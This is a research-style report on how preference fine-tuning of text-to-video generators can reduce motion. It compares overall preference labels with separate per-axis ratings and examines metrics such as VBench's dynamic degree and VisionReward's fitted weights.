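# Overall preference versus separate ratings for detecting lost motion in generated video

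## What does it mean for a video to lose motion, and how are people asked to judge it?

Text-to-video generators are neural networks that turn a written prompt into a short clip. Developers usually train them at length on a very large collection of video, then fine-tune them more briefly to push the output towards what people want. Fine-tuning can make the clips cleaner but also reduce their motion. *DenseDPO* (Wu, Kag and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with a prompt about a popping dancer in a studio who "creates precise isolation movements". (Popping is a street dance of sudden muscle contractions, and an isolation moves one part of the body while the rest holds still.) The base model, meaning the generator before the fine-tuning under study, produces a dancer who moves but has deformed limbs. After fine-tuning on human preferences, the limbs are correct but the dancer is almost static.

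Wu and colleagues picked this pair to illustrate a problem that their own method addresses, so it doesn't show how often the problem occurs, but it does show why it matters which question people are asked. Someone asked which clip is better must weigh a bent limb against a missing dance and could reasonably choose either, while asking which clip moves more avoids that trade-off. Wu and colleagues report that people asked which clip is better often choose a clean, nearly still clip over a moving one with artefacts (visible errors such as distorted limbs or flicker), and call this tendency motion bias.

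### How fine-tuning changes a generator

Most current generators are diffusion models. In training, the developer adds random noise to real clips, and the network learns to predict how to remove it. To make a new clip, the network starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, guided by the prompt. The early steps determine the broad movement, and the later ones fill in detail.

Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Video Generation Models*, a survey of fine-tuning methods, that even before fine-tuning, these models often favour static scenes or very small movements, because a clip with little movement is less likely to contain visible errors.

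Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest way to change the model. The developer continues the original kind of training on a smaller, better set of clips. Wu and colleagues used about 55,000 clips, which they filtered by length, visual quality and amount of motion, and they had GPT-4o check that each prompt described meaningful movement. Nobody compares the generator's own outputs at this stage, so human taste influences the model through the choice of clips.

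Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the generator on pairs of a preferred and a rejected output. Wu and colleagues took 30,000 prompts, generated two five-second clips for each from unrelated noise, and asked people which they preferred. Training then adds noise to both clips in a pair and compares how well the network restores each one with how well a frozen copy from before fine-tuning does. It rewards the network for improving more on the preferred clip than on the rejected one. The label records only which clip the rater preferred, not whether that clip had better hands, a steadier background or simply less motion.

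A third route uses a reward model, which is trained on human judgements to score clips automatically. The developer adjusts the generator so that its clips score higher, either by backpropagating from the score through the generator or by reinforcement learning. People then don't have to judge every new clip, but the score is only a proxy for their judgement. Training can keep raising the score while the quality it is meant to measure falls, which is called reward overoptimisation. A reward model can also have a motion bias, most obviously if the people whose judgements trained it had one.

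### Four meanings of "motion"

Papers often report "motion quality", a label that can cover at least four different things.

Motion amount, which many papers call dynamic degree, is how much the subject and the camera move. Motion smoothness is whether the movement is continuous and free of jerks, even if there is little of it. Physical realism is whether bodies and objects move as they could in the world. For example, feet should land on the floor, and a cup should not pass through a table. Prompt fit is whether the movement matches the action in the prompt, so a prompt for popping should yield popping and not a gentle sway.

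A video can do well on some of these four qualities and badly on others, in almost any combination. A video of a dancer gliding sideways across the studio without moving her legs scores well on amount and smoothness and badly on the other two. Good popping is deliberately jerky, so it can score badly on smoothness. An isolation moves one body part, so the right amount of movement for the studio prompt may be quite small.

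Three related qualities need separate names. Temporal consistency is whether objects and the background keep their identity and shape from frame to frame. Visual quality is how clear, detailed and free of artefacts the frames look. Text alignment is how closely the clip matches the prompt, including how well it shows the requested action.

A fine-tuned model has lost motion when its clips move less than the base model's on prompts that call for movement. The definition excludes prompts that ask for a still scene, because a still clip is correct for those.

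The extreme case is a frozen clip, one good frame repeated for five seconds. Its motion amount is zero. Its smoothness can be perfect, and the reason is easy to follow in VBench, a widely used benchmark that Huang, He and colleagues (2024) introduced in *VBench*. It scores generators on sixteen separate dimensions. For smoothness, the program drops every odd-numbered frame, has a second network guess the missing frames from their neighbours, and measures the average error of the guesses on the 0 to 255 scale of pixel values. The score is

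(255 − average error) / 255.

In a frozen clip, the frames on either side of the missing frame are identical to it. A network that fills the gap with another copy therefore has an error of zero, and the clip scores 1. VBench's measures of temporal consistency also give a frozen clip a perfect score, because they compare the features of each frame with those of the first frame and the previous frame, which match exactly.

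Huang and colleagues added dynamic degree to the benchmark because a completely static video can score well on every other temporal dimension. They suspected that relatively static scenes explained some of the high consistency scores of LaVie, one of the generators they tested.

Later results in *VBench++* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) fit that suspicion. Of the fifteen text-to-video generators in its main table, Gen-2 has the highest smoothness (99.58%) and the lowest dynamic degree (18.89%), while VideoCrafter-0.9 has the lowest smoothness (91.79%) and the highest dynamic degree (89.72%). Among generators that animate a still image, Animate-Anything leads on both smoothness and subject consistency, with a dynamic degree of 2.68%. But smoothness does not require stillness, since Gen-3 reaches 99.23% with a dynamic degree of 60.14%. These results also compare different generators, which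 differ in much besides motion, rather than one generator before and after fine-tuning.

### How VBench computes dynamic degree

Most papers in this field quote a number called dynamic degree when they report that motion has fallen or held steady.

VBench uses a network called RAFT to estimate optical flow, which is how far each pixel's content has moved between one frame and the next. For each pair of neighbouring frames, it averages the largest 5% of the movements, so that a small moving object in a still scene can register. A clip counts as dynamic if enough pairs show enough movement, and as static otherwise. *Edited Endpoints as Partial Goals for Image-to-Video Generation* (2026), which applies this rule, says a pair's movement must exceed 6/256 of the frame's shorter side, and the number of such pairs must be about a quarter of the number of sampled frames. For a clip of 41 frames at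 eight frames per second, that is ten of the forty pairs.

Each clip therefore either passes or fails. *WBench* (2026), which uses the same kind of rule, scores each video as either 100 or 0. The published percentage is the share of a generator's clips that passed. A dynamic degree of 80% means that 80 of every 100 clips exceeded the threshold, but it doesn't measure by how much.

An invented example shows how much that can matter. If the frames are 480 pixels on the shorter side, the threshold is 11.25 pixels. Suppose fine-tuning cuts the movement in every clip from 40 pixels per pair of frames to 12. Dynamic degree stays at 100%, even though most of the motion is gone. If fine-tuning instead cut the movement from 12 pixels to 11, dynamic degree would drop from 100% to zero, though hardly anyone would notice the difference. Real scores change less abruptly because movement varies from clip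 to clip, but the percentage still only counts the clips that pass the threshold. A clip can also pass while holding still for three quarters of its length.

*WorldArena* (2026) replaces the hard cut-off with an S-shaped curve applied to the same flow measurement. A clip at the threshold scores 0.5, and clips with more movement score higher, though the gains shrink well above the threshold. This fixes the counting problem, but the score still misses whatever optical flow leaves out.

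Optical flow measures displacement whether or not the movement is realistic, so a leg that melts into the floor registers much as a leg that kicks does. *Fréchet Video Motion Distance* (2024) reports this problem in VBench, where dynamic degree favours high-quality and low-quality videos alike. It also reports that VBench's smoothness and flicker scores tend to reward smooth or even static clips over good footage of dancing and sports. Some of a base model's dynamic degree may therefore come from its artefacts, and a fine-tuned model that repairs limbs could lose a few points without losing any intended movement. A fall in the score is a reason to look at the clips, but it does not yet prove that the model has lost worthwhile motion.

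*Edited Endpoints* notes that the score also counts camera movement, and in the *VBench* supplement's example of a dynamic clip, a motorcycle turning a corner, the camera and object move together. A clip in which the camera circles a motionless dancer passes. Other measures try to separate camera movement from object movement. According to *Autoregressive View Model* (2026), the motion accuracy score of the WorldScore benchmark compares flow inside the region that the prompt says should move with flow outside it. Babu, Mahapatra and colleagues (2025), in *DynamicEval*, object that VBench and a similar benchmark, EvalCrafter, concentrate on prompts about a subject or on scenes with a static camera. If so, much of the camera movement that raises a generator's score probably wasn't requested in any prompt.

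The dynamic degree calculation does not use the prompt. VBench compensates by computing it on prompts that describe moving animals and vehicles, which always call for some motion. But a dog that spins when the prompt describes it walking passes as easily as one that walks. A separate VBench dimension uses a classifier of human actions to test whether people in the video perform the requested action.

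*HorizonFlow* (2026) points out that neither the score for amount of motion nor the score for smoothness measures how movement is spread over the few frames a generator decodes at once, so it measures stutter with its own statistics.

Huang and colleagues had raters compare clips from four generators for dynamic degree, then calculated how often each generator won according to the raters and according to the automatic score. The correlation between the two sets of win rates was 0.82, compared with 0.998 for smoothness. The paper labels this Spearman's rank correlation, but both sets put the four generators in the same order, which would make a rank correlation of 1; the published win rates give 0.82 as an ordinary linear correlation. The raters and the score therefore agree on which generators produce more motion but disagree somewhat on how much more. The widest gap is for LaVie, which won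 42% of comparisons by the score and 53% by the raters. Four generators are very few for judging how well the score matches what people see.

### How people give their judgement

The simplest method asks raters which of two clips is better overall. Some forms force a choice, which yields a label for every pair, even when the rater is only guessing. Others allow a tie, but DPO needs a winner and a loser, so tied pairs drop out of training. Wu and colleagues collected 30,000 pairs for ordinary DPO and had about 10,000 left after removing ties. Some ties also come from raters who did see a difference. When their labellers judged matched clips second by second, each clip won at least one segment in more than 60% of the pairs. Wu and colleagues argue that in ordinary labelling such a pair becomes a tie or goes to the clip with fewer artefacts.

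The alternative is separate ratings, also called axis-decomposed ratings, with one judgement for each named quality of a clip. Each such quality is an axis. The judgement itself can take several forms:

- A score, say from 1 to 5 for motion amount. It applies to a single clip, but raters need a shared idea of what a 3 looks like.
- A yes/no question, such as "Does the dancer move?" It is easy to answer and coarse, since a slight sway and a full routine both earn a yes.
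- A pairwise choice for each axis: which clip moves more, which has the cleaner frames. Raters find the difference without having to agree on a scale, though the winner on motion may itself be nearly still.

VBench's human raters compare two videos on one axis at a time and choose "A is better", "B is better" or "Same quality". A tie counts as half a win for each side. Written instructions list what to consider and what to ignore. For subject consistency, for example, raters should look at the main subject's appearance and disregard flicker and the prompt. Raters label sixty trial samples first, and a package of sixty goes back for relabelling if a check finds errors in more than 10%. With four generators and five clips from each, every prompt yields thirty pairs, so an axis with about a hundred prompts needs some 3,000 comparisons, and each further axis needs its own set.

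A single study can use both overall preferences and separate judgments. Wu and colleagues trained on overall preferences, then tested the results with pairwise choices on four axes: text alignment, visual quality, temporal consistency and dynamic degree. Their paper uses "dynamic degree" for three measures that may disagree, namely a VBench score, a score from a reward model called VisionReward, and the opinion of human raters.

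Separate ratings may take more work, and they may also lower inter-rater agreement, which is how often different raters give the same clip or pair the same judgement, preferably corrected for matches expected by chance. The ratings may also not be fully independent because of a halo effect, in which a rater's general impression of a clip, or their rating on one axis, influences their ratings on the others. For example, a beautiful clip with no movement may get a higher rating for movement than it should.

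Two questions remain about the dancer and the many clips like hers. When fine-tuning has removed the motion, do overall preferences reveal the loss, or is a separate rating of motion needed to detect it? And how much do separate ratings reduce agreement between raters and the independence of one rating from the next?

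## How much motion does fine-tuning remove?

Published losses of motion range from a few percentage points to more than half of the clips that used to move. These figures come from automatic scores, mostly VBench's dynamic degree, not from people watching the clips.

Fine-tuning can remove motion in two ways. First, if still clips win too many of the comparisons in the preference data, a generator that learns those preferences accurately also learns to produce less motion. The second way is reward overoptimisation, in which continued training can lead the generator to produce clips unlike anything in the reward model's training data. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe this as a general problem of strong optimisation, with superficial features dominating the score so far from the training data. Biased preference pairs need replacing or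 reweighting, while drift calls for updating the reward model as the generator changes or limiting how much the generator can change.

### Still clips in the preference data

Wu and colleagues measured the effect of fine-tuning with ordinary DPO on their roughly 10,000 human-labelled pairs. They tested on VideoJAM-bench, which has 128 prompts about difficult real-world motion, and on MotionBench, their own set of 419 prompts about dynamic human actions. They used two automatic motion scores, VBench's dynamic degree and one from the reward model VisionReward (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024). VisionReward answers 64 yes/no questions about a clip, grouped into nine dimensions, and adds up the weighted answers.

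| Version of the generator | VBench dynamic degree, VideoJAM-bench | VBench dynamic degree, MotionBench | VisionReward dynamic score, VideoJAM-bench | VisionReward dynamic score, MotionBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 84.16 | 83.69 | 0.680 | 0.840 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 83.25 | 84.93 | 0.675 | 0.845 |
| Ordinary DPO | 80.25 | 72.55 | 0.535 | 0.709 |
| DPO on matched pairs | 84.69 | 79.95 | 0.652 | 0.839 |
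| DPO on matched pairs, labelled second by second | 85.38 | 84.73 | 0.680 | 0.858 |

Supervised fine-tuning barely changed either score. Ordinary DPO lowered dynamic degree by 3.9 points on VideoJAM-bench and by 11.1 on MotionBench, while every other automatic score in the two comparisons went up. On VideoJAM-bench, for instance, VBench's imaging quality rose from 55.85 to 60.38, its subject consistency from 88.29 to 91.21, and VisionReward's text alignment from 0.770 to 0.867. Someone who looked only at an average of the scores could easily have missed the loss of motion.

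A drop of 3.9 points on VideoJAM-bench's 128 prompts is equivalent to the clips from about five prompts, and the published scores have no margin of error, so that drop would be weak evidence on its own. The loss is much more credible because the MotionBench drop is equivalent to about 47 prompts and VisionReward's motion score fell on both sets. The size of the loss is less certain. Measured by dynamic degree, it is almost three times as large on MotionBench as on VideoJAM-bench, but measured by VisionReward, it is slightly larger on VideoJAM-bench. Many VideoJAM-bench clips may have slowed down without falling below VBench's threshold, but the averages are not enough to tell whether this happened.

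The matched pairs in the table are the best evidence that the preference data caused the loss of motion. Wu and colleagues made each pair by partly burying a real clip in noise and having the generator restore it twice from different noise. Both results follow the real clip's movement but differ in details such as hands and textures, so a rater can no longer pick a still clip over a moving one. The prompts and training loss were unchanged, and human labeling again left about 10,000 usable pairs. Dynamic degree held on VideoJAM-bench, and its drop on MotionBench shrank by about two thirds.

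The matched clips inherit their movement from real footage that Wu and colleagues had selected partly for its motion, so some of the recovery may come from livelier training clips rather than fairer comparisons. Matched pairs also gave slightly lower visual quality and text alignment than ordinary DPO. Labelling them second by second removed most of that disadvantage, and dynamic degree ended slightly above the base model on both sets of prompts. So this generator, at least, could be trained to produce cleaner frames without losing motion.

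Xu and colleagues found a similar loss when they used a reward model, VisionReward, to choose the training pairs. They picked about 5,000 pairs with a clear gap in total score and ran DPO on CogVideoX-5B for 300 steps. CogVideoX-5B is an open model from 2024, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current generators. The average total score rose from 4.303 to 4.515, while the dynamic score fell by about a third, from 0.053 to 0.034. These are also automatic scores, and they aren't comparable with VisionReward's numbers in the table above. The higher total is unsurprising because VisionReward was used both to choose the training pairs and to score the results. The dynamic dimension also contributes very little to the total. Its fall lowered the total by 0.019, while a gain in one other dimension, which they call preservation, raised it by 0.088.

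To prevent such trades, Xu and colleagues added a rule that a pair enters training only if the winner scores at least as high as the loser on all nine dimensions. A video of a dancer with perfect limbs who barely moves can no longer beat one of a moving dancer with a bent arm, however large the gap in total score. About 28% of the pairs in the ordinary selection broke this rule. Training on only the compliant pairs gave a final dynamic score of 0.042 and a total of 4.573, both better than under ordinary DPO.

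The dynamic score was still about a fifth below the base model's, although no winner had scored lower on motion than its loser. One possible reason is that the rule allows ties. Eight yes/no questions cover the dynamic dimension, and a somewhat slower clip can get the same eight answers as a faster one. The dynamic score also fell under this rule on the smaller CogVideoX-2B, from 0.047 to 0.036.

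Another approach keeps the lopsided pairs but changes how much they count. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *McSc*, had a reward model score the object motion and camera motion in each clip. They then gave the two clips in a pair different weights in the DPO loss:

winner's weight = 0.5 + σ(d)

loser's weight = 2 − winner's weight

Here d is the winner's motion score minus the loser's, summed over object and camera motion, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If both clips move equally, d is 0, both weights are 1, and training is ordinary DPO. If the winner's motion score is 2 points lower, its weight drops to about 0.62, and the generator learns less from that clip.

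The loser's weight meanwhile rises to 1.38. In the formula as printed, this strengthens the push away from the loser, the clip that moved more, so it isn't obvious from the formula alone that the weighting should protect motion.

The measured result is still good. On VideoCrafter2, another 2024 generator, the base model's VBench dynamic degree was 42.50. VideoDPO, an earlier DPO method that takes its labels from an automatic score, lowered it to 32.64, while McSc reached 43.26. Part of the gain may come from better labels, because Yang and colleagues also relabelled VideoDPO's clips with their own reward model and report no motion result for the new labels without weighting. The weighting does seem to contribute, since correcting for object motion alone gave 40.57 and for camera motion alone 38.65, both lower than correcting for the two together. In a human evaluation on 100 groups of clips,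 raters also favoured McSc over VideoDPO on motion, but that comparison left out the base model.

### A generator that leaves the reward model's range

In *CORE*, Su, Han and colleagues (2026) report the largest loss of motion. They trained Wan2.1-1.3B, a small open generator from 2025, against a latent reward model, which scores the generator's compressed representation of a video without converting it to pixels. They had trained the reward model on preference pairs and then frozen it. While the generator learned to raise its score, it also continued ordinary training on real clips, which was meant to keep it from drifting. The motion and quality figures are VBench scores.

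| Training step | Reward | Dynamic degree | Imaging quality | Subject consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.636 | 68.06 | 67.91 | 96.35 |
| 500 | 0.673 | 54.17 | 67.07 | 97.04 |
| 1,000 | 0.742 | 27.78 | 64.23 | 97.59 |

The dynamic degrees correspond to 49, 39 and 20 moving clips out of 72. Subject consistency rose as the clips stopped moving, and imaging quality had hardly changed at step 500, so neither score was much use for detecting the lost motion.

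Su and colleagues attribute the failure to what they call distributional escape, in which the generator moves into a region where the reward model has little or no training data. By step 500, the reward model scored generated clips at 0.753 on average and real clips at only 0.554. The generated clips had also clustered together in the reward model's internal features. In a larger sample from a fixed-reward run, only 1.3% of the nearest neighbours of real clips were generated or of generated clips were real.

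That evidence shows that the generator moved away from the real clips, but not that this alone removed the motion. The reward model already scored generated clips higher than real ones before training began, at 0.666 against 0.551. Its training pairs also came from VideoDPO, the same collection that lowered motion when Yang and colleagues used it for comparison. The reward model may therefore have scored still clips higher from the start, in which case biased data and drift both reduced motion.

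Another experiment in the same paper had a similar result. Su and colleagues kept retraining the reward model on the generator's latest clips to keep it current. Dynamic degree first rose to between 84 and 90, depending on the learning rate, then collapsed to between 17 and 19, so keeping the reward model current was evidently not enough to preserve motion. These runs trained the generator toward a fixed score of 0.9, which it never reached, so training kept pushing it at every step. When the target was instead the score of a real clip for the same prompt, dynamic degree ended at 69.44, compared with 56.94 for the fixed target after the same amount of training.

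Training against a frozen reward model doesn't always remove motion. In a separate run with a frozen reward, dynamic degree was about the same at step 500 as at the start, but imaging quality had dropped from 67.91 to 60.01. In *SHIFT*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained an image-to-video generator, which animates a starting picture, using only a reward for realistic motion. VBench's average motion score rose from 85.89 for the base model to 91.01, while its appearance score fell from 83.68 to 81.62. When a generator exploits a reward, the qualities it loses seem to depend on what the reward leaves out.

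### Runs that kept their motion

Ye and colleagues also compared several methods on the same generator, Stable Video Diffusion. Supervised fine-tuning on about 4,000 short clips halved VBench's dynamic degree, from 0.67 to 0.33. Neither of the two routes explains this loss, because the fine-tuning used no preference pairs and no reward model. The harmless result in Wu and colleagues' table therefore doesn't generalise. Either of two differences could explain the gap. Wu and colleagues filtered their clips for motion, while Ye and colleagues used a standard collection. Wu and colleagues also used a text-to-video generator, whereas Stable Video Diffusion is given the first frame and can do fairly well by barely changing it.

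The preference and reward methods preserved more motion than supervised fine-tuning. On a separate automatic motion score, the base Stable Video Diffusion model got 4.39 and supervised fine-tuning 2.69, while Wu and colleagues' method got 4.34, a reinforcement learning method called FlowGRPO got 4.44, and SHIFT got 4.40. SHIFT rewards realistic motion, continues training on real clips, and keeps updating its reward model. On the newer Wan2.2 5B, it scored 2.93 against 2.96 for the base model, while supervised fine-tuning fell to 1.94. But the methods that preserved motion on Stable Video Diffusion also changed little else, which makes motion easier to preserve. SHIFT raised the overall VBench score only from 84.41 to 84.69.

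Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2025) provide a stronger example in *Identity-Preserving Image-to-Video Generation via Reward-Guided Optimization*. They rewarded three generators for keeping a person's face recognisable and penalised them for departing from the original model. On Wan2.2 5B, face similarity rose from 0.379 to 0.546, while VBench's dynamic degree fell only from 27.79 to 27.26. The other two generators also lost less than a point, though all three scored so low before training that they had little motion to lose. In a user study with 96 volunteers, motion amplitude was about the same before and after training.

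When a larger Wan2.2 model was fine-tuned without the penalty, an AI judge (Gemini 2.5 Pro) flagged 58% of its clips for signs of over-optimisation such as frozen faces and missing expressions, compared with 7% for the base model and 10% for the full method. A stiff face on a walking body is also lost motion, but dynamic degree could easily miss it because that metric averages only the largest movements in the frame.

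Fine-tuning can also increase motion. *CORE* reports that its full method raised dynamic degree from 68.06 to 86.72. The method combines the updated reward model and the real-clip target with a term that pulls generated clips towards real ones. An appendix gives 81.9 and 84.7 for two settings of what appears to be the same method, so the exact gain is uncertain, but all three figures are well above the base model's. Subject consistency fell from 96.35 to 92.89. When Su and colleagues separated still clips from moving ones, the still clips scored 0.98, as before. The whole drop came from the moving clips, which were more numerous and moved more than before fine-tuning.

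## Why can an overall preference miss lost motion?

In many of those training runs, something else improved while motion fell, and an overall preference combines both changes into one vote. A rater who chose the cleaner, slower dancer may not have noticed the slowing, may have noticed but not cared, or may have cared about the dance but cared more about the limbs.

### Adding up the differences

A simple model makes the trade-off explicit. For each axis, subtract the base clip's score from the fine-tuned clip's score and call the difference d. Multiply it by a weight w, which stands for how much raters care about that axis. The overall difference between the two clips is the sum

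D = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + w₃d₃ + …

The Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, converts D into the chance that a rater prefers the fine-tuned clip:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−D))

This is the logistic function. The chance is 50% when D is 0, 73% when D is +1, and 27% when D is −1. The DPO loss that Wu and colleagues use is based on the same formula, but each clip has one overall score instead of several weighted ones.

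An overall preference misses lost motion whenever the weighted gains on the other axes exceed the weighted loss on motion. In an invented example, fine-tuning raises visual quality by 0.6 and temporal consistency by 0.5, but lowers motion amount by 1.0. Raters give the first two axes a weight of 1 each and motion amount a weight of 0.3. D is then 0.6 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.8, so raters prefer the fine-tuned clip overall 69% of the time. If the same raters were asked only which clip moves more, D would be −1.0 and they would choose the fine-tuned clip 27% of the time.

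The result depends on the weight that raters give to motion:

| Weight on motion amount | D | Overall choices won by the fine-tuned clip |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.1 | 75% |
| 0.3 | +0.8 | 69% |
| 1 | +0.1 | 52% |
| 1.1 | 0 | 50% |
| 1.5 | −0.4 | 40% |

The fine-tuned clip loses the vote only if the weight on motion exceeds 1.1. Raters who care about motion as much as visual quality would still narrowly prefer the clip that lost motion. At a weight of 0.3, the loss lowers the win rate from 75% to 69%, but the developer sees only the 69%, because nobody ran the comparison that would have given 75%. A generator that gained 0.8 in visual quality and lost no motion would also win 69% of the time, so the developer can't tell the two apart.

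The example also treats the three changes as separate, although a clip can gain temporal consistency simply by moving less. If the whole 0.5 gain in consistency came from slowing the dancer, the slowing would lower the overall score by 0.3 for lost motion but raise it by 0.5 for consistency, so raters who like motion would end up rewarding its removal. Their weight on motion would have to exceed 0.5 before slowing the dancer lowered the overall score.

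Real raters may not judge videos by a sum with fixed weights. Someone might reject a dance clip with no dancing however clean the frames are, and such a sum can't capture that rule. The weights could also change with the prompt. *MJ-VIDEO* (2025) presents a reward model that sets its weights separately for each prompt and pair of videos. In one of its examples, the first video looks better but doesn't fit the prompt. Another model, which adds up its scores, picks the first video, while *MJ-VIDEO* gives more weight to alignment and picks the second, as people did. The developers chose that example to show their model at its best, but the same reasoning applies to motion, which should matter more for a dance than for a portrait.

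An overall preference can also hide a loss when the weight raters give motion varies by prompt. With the same invented gains and losses, if raters give motion a weight of 1.5 on dance prompts and 0.1 on portraits, the fine-tuned generator wins 40% of the dance comparisons and 73% of the portrait comparisons. With equal numbers of each, it wins 57% overall, which hides that raters usually rejected it on the prompts where movement mattered.

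Still, a plain average of separate scores predicts overall choices fairly well. Yang and colleagues tested two versions of their reward model on MonetBench, a set of video pairs with human preferences. The version that scored each quality separately and averaged the scores matched the human choice in 78% of the pairs that weren't ties. The full version, which they also trained to compare the two videos overall, matched it in 81% to 82%. The weighted sum is therefore a reasonable approximation, and the important question is how large the real weights are.

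### How much weight does motion get?

Xu and colleagues estimated such weights when they built VisionReward. They had 1,795 pairs of videos for which people had stated a preference. The trained reward model, rather than people, answered 64 yes/no questions about each video, with yes counted as 1 and no as 0. Xu and colleagues then subtracted one video's answers from the other's and used logistic regression to find the weights that best predicted the human choices. The regression has the same form as the model above, with 64 axes instead of three.

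They also published the correlation between each answer and human preference, on a scale from −1 to 1. These are some of the results:

| VisionReward's question, shortened | Correlation with preference | Fitted weight |
|---|---|---|
| Object motion is highly dynamic | −0.079 | 0 |
| Object motion is dynamic | −0.024 | 0 |
| Object motion is not minimal | −0.009 | 0 |
| Object motion is not static | −0.014 | 0 |
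| Camera motion is highly dynamic | −0.054 | 0.112 |
| Object movement is very smooth | 0.263 | 0.026 |
| Object movement is completely realistic | 0.338 | 0.439 |
| Details are very refined | 0.324 | 0.429 |
| Video meets all the prompt's requirements | 0.315 | 0.954 |

Raters tended to prefer videos with smoother or more realistic movement, while the amount of movement hardly mattered. Of the 64 questions, only the eight about the amount of motion, four for objects and four for the camera, had a negative correlation with preference.

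Wu and colleagues cite these correlations as a sign of motion bias in people. They are right about the direction, but the correlations are so weak that they suggest near-indifference to motion more than dislike of it. A correlation of −0.079 accounts for about 0.6% of the variation in preference, compared with about 11% for realistic movement. The other three object-motion correlations are even smaller. If Xu and colleagues calculated them on the same 1,795 pairs, chance alone could easily produce correlations anywhere between about −0.05 and 0.05.

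Mistakes by the reward model may have weakened the correlations. On a separate test set, VisionReward answered the four object-motion questions correctly 66% to 78% of the time. It was no more accurate on the questions about very smooth and completely realistic movement (60% and 67%), yet those answers correlate with preference far more strongly.

An overall preference can miss lost motion just because raters don't care about it. If they give motion no weight, a video in which a dancer has stopped moving will beat one in which she dances, as long as her hands look any better.

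The four zero weights are limited evidence about taste because the fitting procedure resets every negative weight to zero after each pass through the data. A zero might mean that object motion made no difference, or that an unrestricted fit would have counted it against a clip. Xu and colleagues justify the reset by saying that a yes answer should always count in a video's favour, and that negative weights arise only because the questions overlap. They write that the correlations are positive, but their table contradicts this for the eight questions about motion amount.

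A zero weight might also mean that other questions already carried the same information. The fit gave zero weight to 35 of the 64 questions, including whether the details are "relatively refined", even though answers to that question correlate with preference at 0.331. That zero doesn't show that raters were indifferent to detail, because a similar question about very refined details has a large weight. Object motion has no similar question with a large weight, since all four of its questions got zero.

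The "highly dynamic" question about camera motion correlates negatively with preference but has a positive weight. Most likely, clips with a moving camera tended to be worse in other respects, but raters slightly favoured camera movement among clips that were otherwise alike. This is only a hint, because the weight is small and has no published margin of error.

The zeros determine how VisionReward scores a clip, whether or not they reflect people's preferences. Its weights add up to 6.28, and the questions about motion amount contribute 0.16 of that, or less than 3%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the largest possible advantage in camera motion raises a clip's predicted chance of winning from 50% to 54%, and an advantage in object motion leaves it at 50%. Very refined details alone raise it to 61%.

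Wu and colleagues argue that the regression passes the raters' motion bias on to the reward model. In their tests, the model usually scored a frozen copy of a clip above the original. They recommend training reward models to predict separate ratings instead of an overall preference. Lost motion would then show up in its own rating, but anyone who combines the ratings into one score has to choose weights again.

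These weights also come from a particular set of clips. Xu and colleagues used a collection of prompts written by real users and made the videos with three generators from 2024. Raters might well give motion more weight if the prompts were chosen for difficult movement.

### Do raters like stillness, or do still clips just look better?

Preference can correlate negatively with motion even if every rater enjoys movement, because generated clips often have more flaws when they contain more motion. Raters who pick the cleaner clip will then also pick the one with less motion.

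In another invented pair under the same model, one clip scores 1.0 higher on motion and the other scores 0.5 higher on visual quality. Raters like motion, but they give it a weight of only 0.3, compared with 1 for quality. For the moving clip, D is 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, so it wins only 45% of the time. If most pairs look like this one, the preference data will favour clips with less motion, and a generator trained on that data will learn to produce less motion.

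There is good evidence that generated clips have this pattern, although most of it comes from automatic scores. Yang and colleagues report a strong negative correlation between motion and visual quality, and they designed their motion-weighted training to counteract it. Their own reward model, trained on about 121,000 annotated videos from five public datasets, including VisionReward's, produced both sets of scores. The correlation could therefore reflect real flaws in the moving clips, or a bias against moving clips that the model learned from its annotators. Either way, the correlation doesn't measure how much motion matters when a person chooses between two clips.

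*Evaluation of Text-to-Video Generation Models* (2024) describes a similar pattern across several generators. Most of them, including highly ranked ones such as Gen-2, Pika and VideoCrafter2, produced mainly clips with little motion. Automatic scores for naturalness, smoothness, and the consistency of subject and background fell as motion increased, with correlations stronger than 0.5. This is partly because smoothness and consistency scores favour still clips, as they do in *VBench*. The paper concludes that developers can raise their benchmark scores by generating clips that move less.

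In the human ratings from *VideoScore* (2024), by contrast, dynamic degree had very little correlation with any other axis, while visual quality and temporal consistency had a correlation of 0.6. One distorted video got the lowest score on everything except dynamic degree. Raters were instructed to judge dynamic degree only by the amount of change, whatever the visual quality or content, which may have helped keep the ratings separate. The clips were also only one to three seconds long, which leaves less time for a moving body to become distorted. The strong negative correlation that Yang and colleagues found therefore doesn't hold for all generated video, and it may depend on the clips and on who scores them.

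Wu and colleagues made matched pairs from real footage, and training on them preserved most of the motion. This result can't show whether raters prefer stillness or cleanness in ordinary pairs, because the two clips in each matched pair moved equally, so neither preference could have favoured a slower clip. A direct test would need pairs that are equally clean but differ in how much they move.

### What the raters were told to consider

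Wu and colleagues argue that motion bias arises because a clean static video looks more real to most people than a flawed moving one. They compare it to verbosity bias in language models, where annotators often favour longer answers. Their evidence about the raters is indirect, since they infer the bias mainly from the motion their generator lost in training and from similar losses in earlier work.

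Their labelling instructions may be another cause. Labellers chose the better video, or a tie, by considering text alignment, visual quality and temporal consistency, but not the amount of motion. A still clip can easily do well on temporal consistency and, with current generators, on visual quality. Labellers who followed the instructions exactly would therefore often have chosen the stiller clip, whatever their own taste. This corresponds to the top row of the table in the first invented example, where motion has no weight and the fine-tuned clip wins 75% of the time.

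Motion could still influence the choice through text alignment. Wu and colleagues chose prompts that call for movement, such as skateboard jumps and spinning kicks, so a motionless figure usually failed to match the prompt. But a dancer standing still in a studio matches most of the words in a prompt about a dancer in a studio, and alignment was only one of three considerations. A labeller who thought the missing dance cancelled out the cleaner limbs would naturally have called the pair a tie, so some of the pairs in which motion counted most may have dropped out before training.

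GPT o3, the AI model that replaced the human labellers, was asked a narrower question: which video has fewer artefacts? That is sensible for matched pairs, but for pairs generated from unrelated noise it would favour a frozen clip, because nothing in it could go wrong.

Other studies have put motion into the overall question. *MotiF* (2024), a paper on generators that animate a still image, first has raters choose the better of two videos, with no ties allowed. They then justify the choice by picking any of four reasons. The first reason listed is object motion, with a note that camera movement alone doesn't count. The paper's reason for using a single overall choice is that separate questions often give mixed results, which make it hard to say which generator won. Raters who know that motion is an accepted reason may look for it, even though they still cast only one overall vote.

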